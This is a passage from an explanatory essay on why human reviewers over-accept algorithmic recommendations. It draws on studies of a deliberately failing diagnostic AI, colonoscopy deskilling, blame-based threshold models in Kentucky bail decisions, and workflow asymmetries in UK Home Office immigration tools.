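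The researchers told all participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. Each participant heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI gave the correct answer for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

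The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the AI's recommendation before the recording. The other half first classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the case before a recommendation can influence them.

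Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the second, third and fourth blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unassisted answers from the group that judged first. They caught some of the AI's errors, but they would have made more correct diagnoses without it.

Judging first didn't help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The initial answers of people who judged first did not become significantly less accurate across the four blocks, so they lost accuracy when they revised. In the last block,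 anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

Effort can't explain those switches. These participants had already reached their own answers and could keep them without filling in a form or getting a second signature. In Holstein and colleagues' condition, the effort λ had already been made, so only the two probabilities mattered. A participant who still believed that the AI was 96% accurate, and that she was less accurate, had good reason to switch. Her mistake was to keep trusting the 96% figure when it no longer applied.

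After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing a decline in reliability, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The early decline may have been hard to spot because a doctor would often disagree with even a very accurate system, and a couple of extra disagreements could be chance. For example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on about 2.6 of the ten recordings in the first block, 4.4 in the second and 5 in the third. In the last block she would disagree about eight times, which is much harder to attribute to chance unless she doubts her own judgement.

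Participants seem to have doubted themselves. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers fell across the blocks even though their accuracy held up. Schlicker and colleagues report that this confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI, and tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement before they questioned the system. The difference is mainly in timing, since confidence after seeing the recommendation and trust in the AI each fell by a little over a third of a point on five-point scales across both groups.

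In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants only 81.5%, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. The same participants relied too little on the system while it worked and too much once it failed, so more scepticism throughout would have helped them in the last block but hurt them in the first. They needed a way to notice the change. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect it because they can monitor a system's output across many patients.

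The trial leaves some doubt about how doctors would behave in a clinic. The participants had no patient in front of them and little clinical information. The AI's performance collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, whereas a real fault might develop more slowly or come and go. Because the last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, the researchers couldn't tell which of the two was mainly responsible for that block's results. Fatigue and time pressure would probably make a fault even harder to notice in everyday work.

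### Whether skill fades with use

People may become worse at judging cases alone if using a recommendation system gives them less practice. This would lower P_H and probably raise λ, because an unpractised person finds the work harder. If Marta's accuracy fell from 85% to 80% and the effort of judging a case herself rose from 1 to 1.5, the lowest system accuracy she would accept would fall from 75% to 65%.

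The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

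The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the decline.

Other changes at the time might explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University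 of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

The examinations with AI strengthen this doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although that difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill could explain both lower rates if the software only partly made up for it. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues add that the largest drops came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly reflect an unusually good first period followed by a return to normal.

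A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

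| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate at the start, but a modest loss of skill is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of roughly five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which lasted several years, so ordinary progress could have hidden some decline. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced.

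The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors no longer have the software. Such fading would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

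A temporary lapse still matters for anyone who reviews recommendations every day. P_H, the accuracy a person would achieve on the case in front of her, falls whether she has forgotten how to examine a case or has stopped examining it carefully. If the cause is inattention, a break from the software might restore her accuracy, but an official like Marta works with it all day and doesn't get that break.

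## How blame makes it risky to reject a recommendation

An official who checks a file carefully and disagrees with the software's recommendation still has to decide whether to reject it. If she rejects it and turns out to be wrong, she will have ignored a warning that is on record, but if she accepts it and the decision is wrong, she can point to the software. This difference can lead her to accept a recommendation she still thinks is wrong.

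### How blame moves the threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model of a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Their main example is a judge who must jail a defendant before trial, which is the safe action, or release him, which is the risky one. The outcome is bad if the defendant would commit a crime or miss his court date once free, and good if he would do neither. The model has four costs:

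- c_I is the cost of jailing a defendant who would have behaved.
- c_II is the cost of releasing a defendant who then offends or fails to appear.
- Δ_I is an extra loss to the judge if she jails a defendant against a recommendation to release him, and he would have behaved.
- Δ_II is an extra loss to the judge if she releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail him, and the outcome is bad.

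The judge weighs c_I and c_II, the harms to society, as society would, but she alone bears Δ_I and Δ_II. Her preferences are "recommendation-dependent" because the same mistake hurts her more when the software had advised against it.

Let p be her estimate of the risk, based on everything she knows, including the recommendation. Without the extra losses, releasing the defendant costs p·c_II on average and jailing him costs (1 − p)·c_I. She therefore releases him when:

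p·c_II ≤ (1 − p)·c_I, or p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

If c_I is 1 and c_II is 3, one release that goes wrong is as bad as three needless detentions, so she releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less.

A recommendation to jail the defendant raises the cost of a bad release from c_II to c_II + Δ_II. She now releases him only when:

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

With Δ_II at 6, the limit falls to 1/10. A defendant with a 15% risk would have gone free if the software had made no recommendation, but now he stays in jail. The judge herself still puts his risk at 15%, after taking into account whatever she learned from the software.

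A recommendation to release works in the opposite direction. It raises the cost of a needless detention to c_I + Δ_I, so the limit becomes:

p ≤ (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + Δ_I + c_II)

With Δ_I at 2, she releases people with a risk of up to 50%.

In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people accepted weaker evidence after seeing a recommendation, even though nobody would have held a mistake against them. A lower threshold therefore doesn't prove that someone fears blame. Blame could lower the threshold further in an office or a court.

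### Why a recommendation can be worse than none

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the expected harm to society never falls as the extra losses grow. To see how quickly it can rise, suppose a judge has 1,000 defendants whom the software recommends jailing, with risks spread evenly between 0% and 50%. The table measures the harm to society in needless detentions, counting one bad release as three.

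| Δ_II | Highest risk she releases | Extra people jailed | Extra cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 10% | 300 | 90 |
| 16 | 5% | 400 | 160 |

When Δ_II rises from 1 to 6, the judge jails three times as many extra people, but the extra loss is nine times as high. This is because a small fear of blame affects only close calls, where jail is almost as good a choice as release, while a larger fear also leads the judge to jail people who should clearly have gone free.

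Even accurate information can then do harm. Suppose a judge has 1,000 other defendants who each seem to her to have a 16% risk. She releases them all, and 160 offend or fail to appear, for a total loss of 480. A risk tool correctly separates them into 500 people with a 20% risk, whom it recommends jailing, and 500 with a 12% risk, whom it recommends releasing. Both risks are below 25%, so a judge who cared only about outcomes would still release everyone. A judge with a Δ_II of 6 jails the riskier group, 400 of whom would have behaved, for a loss of 400. Of the 500 she releases, 60 offend or fail to appear, which adds 180 and brings the total to 580.

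The obvious remedy is a tool that recommends jail less readily. McLaughlin and Spiess show that designers should usually issue a recommendation less often if people follow it too much, and they also discuss withholding it in doubtful cases. But if the tool must always recommend one action or the other, redesigning it may not be enough, because they prove that in some settings every possible pattern of such recommendations does worse than giving no recommendations.

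In the model, blame has the most influence when the judge is unsure. She bears the extra loss only if she turns out to be wrong, so if she is certain, she can reject the recommendation without fear. Paperwork takes the same effort whether she is right or wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess don't include it in their model, but it is easy to add. If rejecting always adds 0.5 to the judge's loss, she releases only when 9p + 0.5 ≤ 1 − p, and her limit falls from 10% to 5%. Finding the repair log would remove most of Marta's fear of blame, but she would still have to fill in all the forms. McLaughlin and Spiess mention that rejecting a recommendation may also trigger an audit, which is more like paperwork than blame because it takes time even if the auditor finds nothing wrong.

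They give two reasons why people might bear these extra losses, one of which is institutional. A doctor who faces a malpractice claim has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can explain a bad hire more easily if every assessment was favourable. Institutions also tend to punish risky errors more than safe ones. An unnecessary medical test may annoy an insurer but rarely leads to a lawsuit, and nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Δ_II is therefore likely to be larger than Δ_I.

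The other reason is psychological. A recommended action, like other defaults, can become a reference point, and according to prospect theory, people feel a loss relative to such a point more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge weighs losses three times as heavily as gains, a bad release against advice feels like a loss of 9 instead of 3, so her Δ_II is 6 even though nobody else blames her. Protecting people from lawsuits or complaints might then do less than expected to help them judge independently.

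### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

This model is hard to test because most software introduces predictions and recommendations together. If judges then decide differently, it may be because the prediction gave them new information about the defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges already had risk predictions when the state added recommendations.

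From March 2011, Kentucky used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. The checklist added up points for facts such as an earlier failure to appear or another pending case. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the exact score.

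In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how the state calculated risk scores. Following the recommendation required a large change in practice, because 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. The bail decision could mean months in jail for a defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he couldn't pay $7,500.

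Judges had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, but Albright reports that a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Some parts of the law were stricter. Under the 2011 version of *Pretrial release and bail options* in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, a court "shall order" release without payment for a low-risk defendant. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), created by the same reform, required courts to give reasons in a written order when they denied release to certain drug defendants. The current bail section, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, also requires written reasons when a court refuses release under the section's rules on earning credit towards bail for time in jail. But judges could ordinarily reject the recommendation in a few seconds, so effort can't explain much of what followed.

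Albright compares two theories. If a recommendation only conveys a prediction, it should have had no effect, because judges could already learn a defendant's risk level. If it reduces the blame judges face for a release that goes wrong, lenient bail should have become more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same among high-risk ones.

### How large the effect was

Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. She excluded offences for which the new law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because this might have changed the mix of defendants. She used a method called differences-in-differences, comparing the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk ones. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, from a baseline of 31%, with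 no similar rise among high-risk cases.

This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the recommendation. Albright found no sign of diverging trends before the law took effect, but she had less than three months of earlier data, so she also compared cases just above and below the high-risk cut-off. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 pose almost the same risk, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 points got the recommendation.

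The two also differ in the label the judge hears, "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and defendants with 14 points are more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law changed, so Albright measured how much the gap in lenient bail at the cut-off changed after June 2011. She did the same at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gaps are in percentage points.

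| Cut-off | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 (not significant) |

The 6.2 points may slightly overstate the effect of the recommendation. Before the reform, a pretrial officer could leave out the risk level. Afterwards, the law required the officer and judge to discuss it, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they now heard the risk level.

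Albright corrected for this as follows. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", F the effect of the difference in felony convictions, and ω (omega) the share of cases in which judges used the risk level before the reform. Then:

gap before = ω·L + F

gap after = R + L + F

Subtracting the first from the second gives 6.2 = R + (1 − ω)·L. The low-to-moderate cut-off, where only the label changes, gives an estimate of ω. The label's effect there before the reform was 80% (7.9/9.9) of its effect afterwards, which suggests that judges used the level in about 80% of cases. If ω is 0.8, L is at most 8.1 percentage points (6.5/0.8), which it reaches if F is zero. R must then lie between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so the recommendation raised lenient bail by roughly 30–40% for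 marginal cases.

The lower end of this range depends heavily on ω, which Albright estimated from a few months of data. If judges had used the risk level in only half of cases before the reform, the same equations would allow R to be zero. Her other check is more reassuring. She looked at defendants with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, whose low risk a judge could see without a label. The share of them given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

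Albright's estimate for marginal cases in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* has changed between versions. It was 50% in a March draft (Albright, 2024), 40% in the Minneapolis Fed working paper, and 30–40% in the April 2025 version and the latest abstract.

If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, judges still rejected the law's recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied, by requiring money or ordering detention. A recommendation can therefore change many decisions even when people reject it more often than not. The increase in lenient bail may not have kept many people out of jail, since some defendants would have paid. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the tool.

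### Cover for following and penalties for deviating

Albright explains the increase slightly differently from how McLaughlin and Spiess would. In their model, the judge is penalized more than usual for a mistake if she went against the recommendation, and the same as usual if she followed it. In Albright's model, following the recommendation gives the judge cover, so she is penalized less for a mistake than she would be without any recommendation.

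A penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation and cover for mistakes made by following it could produce the same decisions. The judge releases people with a risk of up to 25% because she weighs a needless detention at 1 and a bad release at 3. When the software recommends release, a penalty of 2 for wrongly jailing someone raises her limit to 3/(3 + 3), or 50%. Cover that reduces the weight of a bad release from 3 to 1 raises it to 1/(1 + 1), which is also 50%. We therefore can't tell from the rise in lenient bail which one caused it.

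The circumstances in Kentucky make cover the more likely explanation. A judge who required money bail against the recommendation would have faced a penalty only if somebody could show that she was wrong, which nobody can do while the defendant is in jail. But when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake. Albright told McKay that after the reform "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

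Albright gives anecdotes of officials deflecting blame and of others facing or fearing it. During New York's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't match the defendant's risk assessment. A school therapist described worrying about letting someone go after software had rated that person high risk. These anecdotes can't show how common such fears are.

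The quality of judges' decisions depends partly on whether a recommendation gives them cover or exposes them to a penalty. In McLaughlin and Spiess's basic model, the judge weighs errors as society would, so any fear of deviating from the recommendation makes her decisions worse on average. But a judge may already fear headlines about released defendants. Suppose a bad release does three times as much harm to society as a needless detention, but she gives it nine times the weight. She then releases only people with a risk of up to 10%, when the right limit is 25%. A recommendation to release corrects this if it gives her enough cover to lower that weight from nine to three. Albright notes that recommendations could bring judges' incentives closer to public goals in this way. The result depends on whether the people who set the recommendation have the right goal, since the same cover would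 also help a legislature that wanted judges to jail more people.

Albright's data on judges' decisions don't show whether the judges feared blame. They may have set more lenient bail because they felt bound by the law's words "shall order", or because they took the new law as a sign of what the public now wanted. Judges often rejected the recommendations, which suggests that most didn't feel strictly bound, but a sense of duty could still have influenced some of them. Albright's wording has also become broader. The 2024 draft attributed the results to "reputational cover", whereas her latest abstract describes them as consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

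Other studies of official recommendations also find strong effects but don't isolate the effect of blame. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that the US immigration authority released half as many people after its risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions also changed at that time, so new information may explain some of the drop. She also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that sentences shifted when somebody had miscalculated the range in the sentencing guidelines. A miscalculated range contains no extra information about the offender, but judges who didn't notice the mistake may have thought it did.

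### Judges before an election

If blame matters, judges should follow recommendations more closely when more people are watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* with judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, those up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

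The timing makes it hard to explain the change by what judges believed about the software. An election doesn't make risk predictions more accurate, and judges had no reason to forget after the election what they had learned from them. But an election does make the personal consequences worse for a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this would mean a larger Δ_II and a lower limit for release.

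The recommendation may not have been the main cause, however. Judges may want to look tougher before an election with or without software, and high-risk defendants are the obvious people to be tough on. Albright mentions an earlier finding by Angelova and her co-authors that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, so public attention to one case can make judges harsher in others. Data on whether judges also detained more people against recommendations to release would help separate the two explanations.

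Whichever explanation is right, Angelova and colleagues found that the extra caution did little to change pretrial misconduct, and they concluded that this kind of scrutiny won't make judges use predictions more effectively. Holstein and colleagues' model predicts that people will think harder about whether a recommendation is right when they have more to lose from any wrong decision, since checking is then more worthwhile. But voters notice bad releases and rarely notice needless detentions, so elections mainly give judges more to lose from a bad release. A judge can avoid that mistake by following every recommendation to detain, without checking anything.

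### What mock jurors think of doctors

Doctors worry about lawsuits. In an experiment published in 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he had accepted it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve their judgement of him.

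Every version of the story included an AI recommendation, so this experiment can't show whether accepting the advice protected the doctor or rejecting it counted against him. A doctor who accepted standard advice also gave standard care, which may have counted in his favour anyway. A 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues included a version without AI. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether he was liable. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if no AI was involved. If the AI had also missed it, they were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than if no AI was involved.

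These mock jurors therefore penalised the radiologist for disagreeing with a correct AI, but were little or no more lenient when he agreed with a wrong one. The pattern fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model better than Albright's. The difference from Kentucky makes sense, because a legislature had told the judges what to do, while a hospital's software has no such authority. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and many malpractice claims never reach them. The experiments therefore can't measure a doctor's actual legal risk, though they may still describe what she fears. A radiologist who expects this kind of treatment has good reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even if she is fairly sure it's a false alarm.

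### Whether accepting is safe

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who work with automation are often blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over it. She called such a person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators got much of the blame although a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

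A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, both supports the argument and complicates it. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Relying on the software to drive didn't protect her. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices, but they also found that she had been looking at her phone. Blaming her was therefore at least partly fair, which is harder to say of blaming the operators at Three Mile Island.

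If people also get the blame for errors they accepted, this should reduce the pressure to accept. Suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge suffers an additional loss, a, if she follows the recommendation and jails someone who would have behaved. She releases a defendant when:

p ≤ (c_I + a) / (c_I + a + c_II + Δ_II)

With c_I at 1, c_II at 3 and Δ_II at 6, her limit was 10%. If a is 2, the limit rises to 3/12, or 25%, the same as it was without blame. Blame distorts her choice only when it is out of proportion to the harm, so she doesn't need to face equal blame for both mistakes. Here a bad release does three times as much harm as a needless detention and brings three times as much extra blame.

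Accepted errors may also not often attract this much blame, because someone has to discover them first. A missed tumour or a fatal crash eventually comes to light, but a needless detention before trial usually doesn't, so *a* may be close to zero for the judge. Where accepted errors do come to light, accepting a recommendation can be risky, but still less risky than rejecting it. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, many participants found the radiologist liable even when the AI had also missed the abnormality, but more did so when the AI had found it.

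Elish's objection also concerns people who couldn't realistically have done better. Blame can encourage an official to check a recommendation only if she has the time and information to do so. Without them, raising *a* may make her reject more recommendations without helping her choose which ones to reject. Blaming her also lets the people who designed the system or set the workload avoid responsibility.

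Marta could be blamed for either mistake, but rejecting the recommendation is riskier for her. If she wrongly suspends Ms Daly's benefit, Ms Daly can appeal and the office can restore the payments, and the file will show that Marta followed the recommendation. If she continues the payments and Ms Daly turns out to have a partner, the mistake will be easy to trace to Marta, because the form that makes rejecting slow also puts on file the ground she picked, the justification she typed and her name.

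## How workflow rules, deadlines and targets favour acceptance

Marta has to fill in a form when she rejects a recommendation, and the time this takes would discourage her even if nobody read the form. How much time it takes depends on ordinary office rules about who has to give reasons, how long a decision stays open to changes, and how many cases staff must clear in a day. Managers may write these rules without intending to make staff agree with the software.

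### How IPIC puts a case in front of a caseworker

The UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out work for its immigration enforcement staff. The tool covers roughly 41,000 people who may face removal from the country, according to the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*. Its inputs include each person's name, gender, nationality, date of birth and immigration history. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025), which summarises the campaign group's complaint about the tool, also lists sensitive records, such as health problems and criminal convictions, and "associations data" that links people to others who have dealt with the criminal justice system.

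The Home Office described how IPIC works during a dispute over a freedom of information request. Its description appears in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's information and data protection regulator. IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. The conditions are mostly secret, but a hypothetical rule might select everyone whose last appeal has failed and who holds a valid passport, and recommend that a caseworker consider removal.

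A rule first searches the widest possible pool of records. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool returns them in ranked order. A caseworker then accepts each recommendation if the action is appropriate or rejects it if not. If she accepts, she still has to enter the action in the Home Office's main casework system before anything happens.

The International Bar Association calls IPIC "AI-powered", while the Home Office says that it was not trained on data and does no profiling. Whether a recommendation comes from a fixed rule or a trained model affects how errors arise, but the caseworker has the same two buttons either way.

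Privacy International reports that caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to revise a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The Guardian's November 2024 report on the training manuals supports the first claim. It said that officials wrote an explanation and ticked boxes to reject a recommendation, but clicked a button and confirmed that they had updated the case on other systems to accept one. The claim about revision time rests on Privacy International's reading of the documents.

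The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, sets no targets for how many they accept or reject, and has a person review every recommendation before any decision that would affect an irregular migrant. All of this could be true and rejecting a recommendation could still take longer than accepting it. Encouragement in a user guide doesn't shorten the rejection form, and a caseworker with no target for rejections may still have many cases to get through.

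A better argument for the Home Office is that an extra step follows acceptance. If the caseworker has to open a second system and enter the action there, accepting takes work too, and rejecting might be quicker overall. Whether the process favours acceptance depends on how long each task takes and whether her managers count it as progress. They are probably more likely to count an action entered in the casework system than a note explaining why she took none.

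The harm from accepting a bad recommendation is also unclear, because the Home Office describes IPIC in two ways. In one passage it says that IPIC recommends "what the next immigration action to be considered could be", and in another that it only recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise. A recommended action gives the caseworker a proposal to start from, while a bad recommendation about priority might only waste a few hours. Privacy International says the recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal and the denial of services.

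### The price of a written reason

A small amount of extra work can change a decision even after the caseworker has studied the file. Suppose writing reasons costs her 2 points of effort, and a correct decision is worth 10 points more to her than a wrong one. These numbers are invented. Let q be the probability, in her own judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. If she rejects it, she is right with probability q but pays the 2 points. If she accepts it, she is right with probability 1 − q and pays nothing. Rejecting is better for her when:

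10q − 2 > 10(1 − q), or q > 0.6

To reject the recommendation, she therefore has to think her own answer is 60% likely to be right and the system's only 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If she puts the chance of an error at 55%, she accepts the recommendation even though she thinks it is probably wrong. The earlier effort condition was about the work of forming a view, whereas this caseworker has already formed hers and is deciding whether to act on it.

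More generally, if a correct decision is worth V more than a wrong one, rejecting costs k and accepting costs m, she rejects when:

q > ½ + (k − m) / 2V

| Extra cost of rejecting (k − m), with V = 10 | How likely an error must be before she rejects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | She never rejects |

The bias depends only on how much more effort it takes to reject a recommendation than to accept it. If entering an accepted action in the casework system takes 1 point of effort, the limit falls from 60% to 55%, and if it takes 2, the bias disappears. Requiring equally long reasons for both choices would also remove the bias, but the office would spend far more time on paperwork.

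Like the effort of checking a case, V covers only what is at stake for the caseworker, and a migrant may have far more to lose from a wrong decision.

Asking for an explanation when someone rejects a recommendation makes careless rejections less likely, and it can show the people who write the rules where a rule goes wrong. An acceptance without reasons gives them no such information. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from each feature or business rule every year, which could reveal a faulty rule. Finding out whether caseworkers catch the errors would also require comparing their decisions with the files.

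### How long a decision stays open

The effect of the unequal time for revisions is harder to predict. Suppose caseworkers wrongly accept 100 recommendations and wrongly reject another 100, and notice each mistake at a random point in the next ten days. If they can change an acceptance for one day and a rejection for five, they can correct about ten of the wrong acceptances and 50 of the wrong rejections. Corrected acceptances become rejections and corrected rejections become acceptances, so the final record contains about 40 more acceptances than it would without corrections. The real time limits may be different.

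A longer period could also make a hesitant caseworker more willing to reject, because she knows that she can change her mind later. An accepted action takes effect only through the casework system, so she may be able to withdraw it there after IPIC has closed the recommendation. The unequal periods probably favour acceptance when people tend to find their mistakes late, but the size of the effect depends on how often they revisit a case.

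New information could lead a caseworker to reconsider a recommendation, but often only the migrant has it. A person who knows that a tool has recommended her removal can send a medical report or point out that a record belongs to someone else. Privacy International says that people subject to IPIC received no information about its role in their cases. In *The Computer Says So*, a comparison of automated recommendations in three countries' immigration systems, Schwarzmann (2024) wrote that none of the migrants she represented as a lawyer had been told about such a tool. Without migrants' evidence, a caseworker may never become sure enough to reject a recommendation when rejecting it is harder than accepting it.

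### Reviews of electronic tags

The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) covers people on immigration bail whom the Home Office tracks by GPS, using either an ankle tag or a portable tracker known as a non-fitted device. According to *‘Constantly on edge’* (2023), Home Office guidance requires a review every three months, and also when the person makes representations or when staff consider a breach of bail conditions. The report raised concerns that reviews were not happening as they should, and called for meaningful involvement by a human decision-maker.

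The EMRT can recommend that a person keep the ankle tag or move to a non-fitted device, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation. Privacy International says the reviewer has no broader discretion. Suppose she thinks a seriously ill man shouldn't be under GPS tracking at all. Rejecting a recommendation to keep his tag would typically move him to another tracking device rather than end the tracking.

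The tool can also calculate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the ankle tag before they may move to the other device. If the score gave someone a minimum of twelve months and staff treated it as binding, the reviewer couldn't change the device at three, six or nine months, however thoroughly they examined the file. Schwarzmann suggests replacing "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making". The second term fits this case well because an earlier calculation limits what the later reviewer can do.

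Some of the evidence in the file may also depend on an automatic rule. Privacy International found signs of an unpublished policy that treats any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions, and says the EMRT uses these periods to assess compliance. A flat battery could therefore count as a breach. To reject the recommendation confidently, the reviewer would have to find out why the tag lost contact, and the tag's data might not show the reason.

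### The complaint to the regulator

Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. It argues that the unequal duties are "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. It also argues that some features, including the harm score, amount to decisions without meaningful human involvement, which is a separate legal test. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in the two tools, or at least to make their use lawful.

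The Home Office can cite a November 2024 ruling in which the ICO accepted its explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but the ruling was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents. The ICO allowed it to, because migrants might use the details to avoid enforcement. The ICO did not examine how long caseworkers spent on each recommendation or how often they rejected one, and the ruling concerned IPIC, not the EMRT. Privacy International's reading of the guides shows what the rules require, but not how caseworkers behave. The number of rejections and the time staff took over them would be better evidence than either side's description.

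### Claims denied in batches

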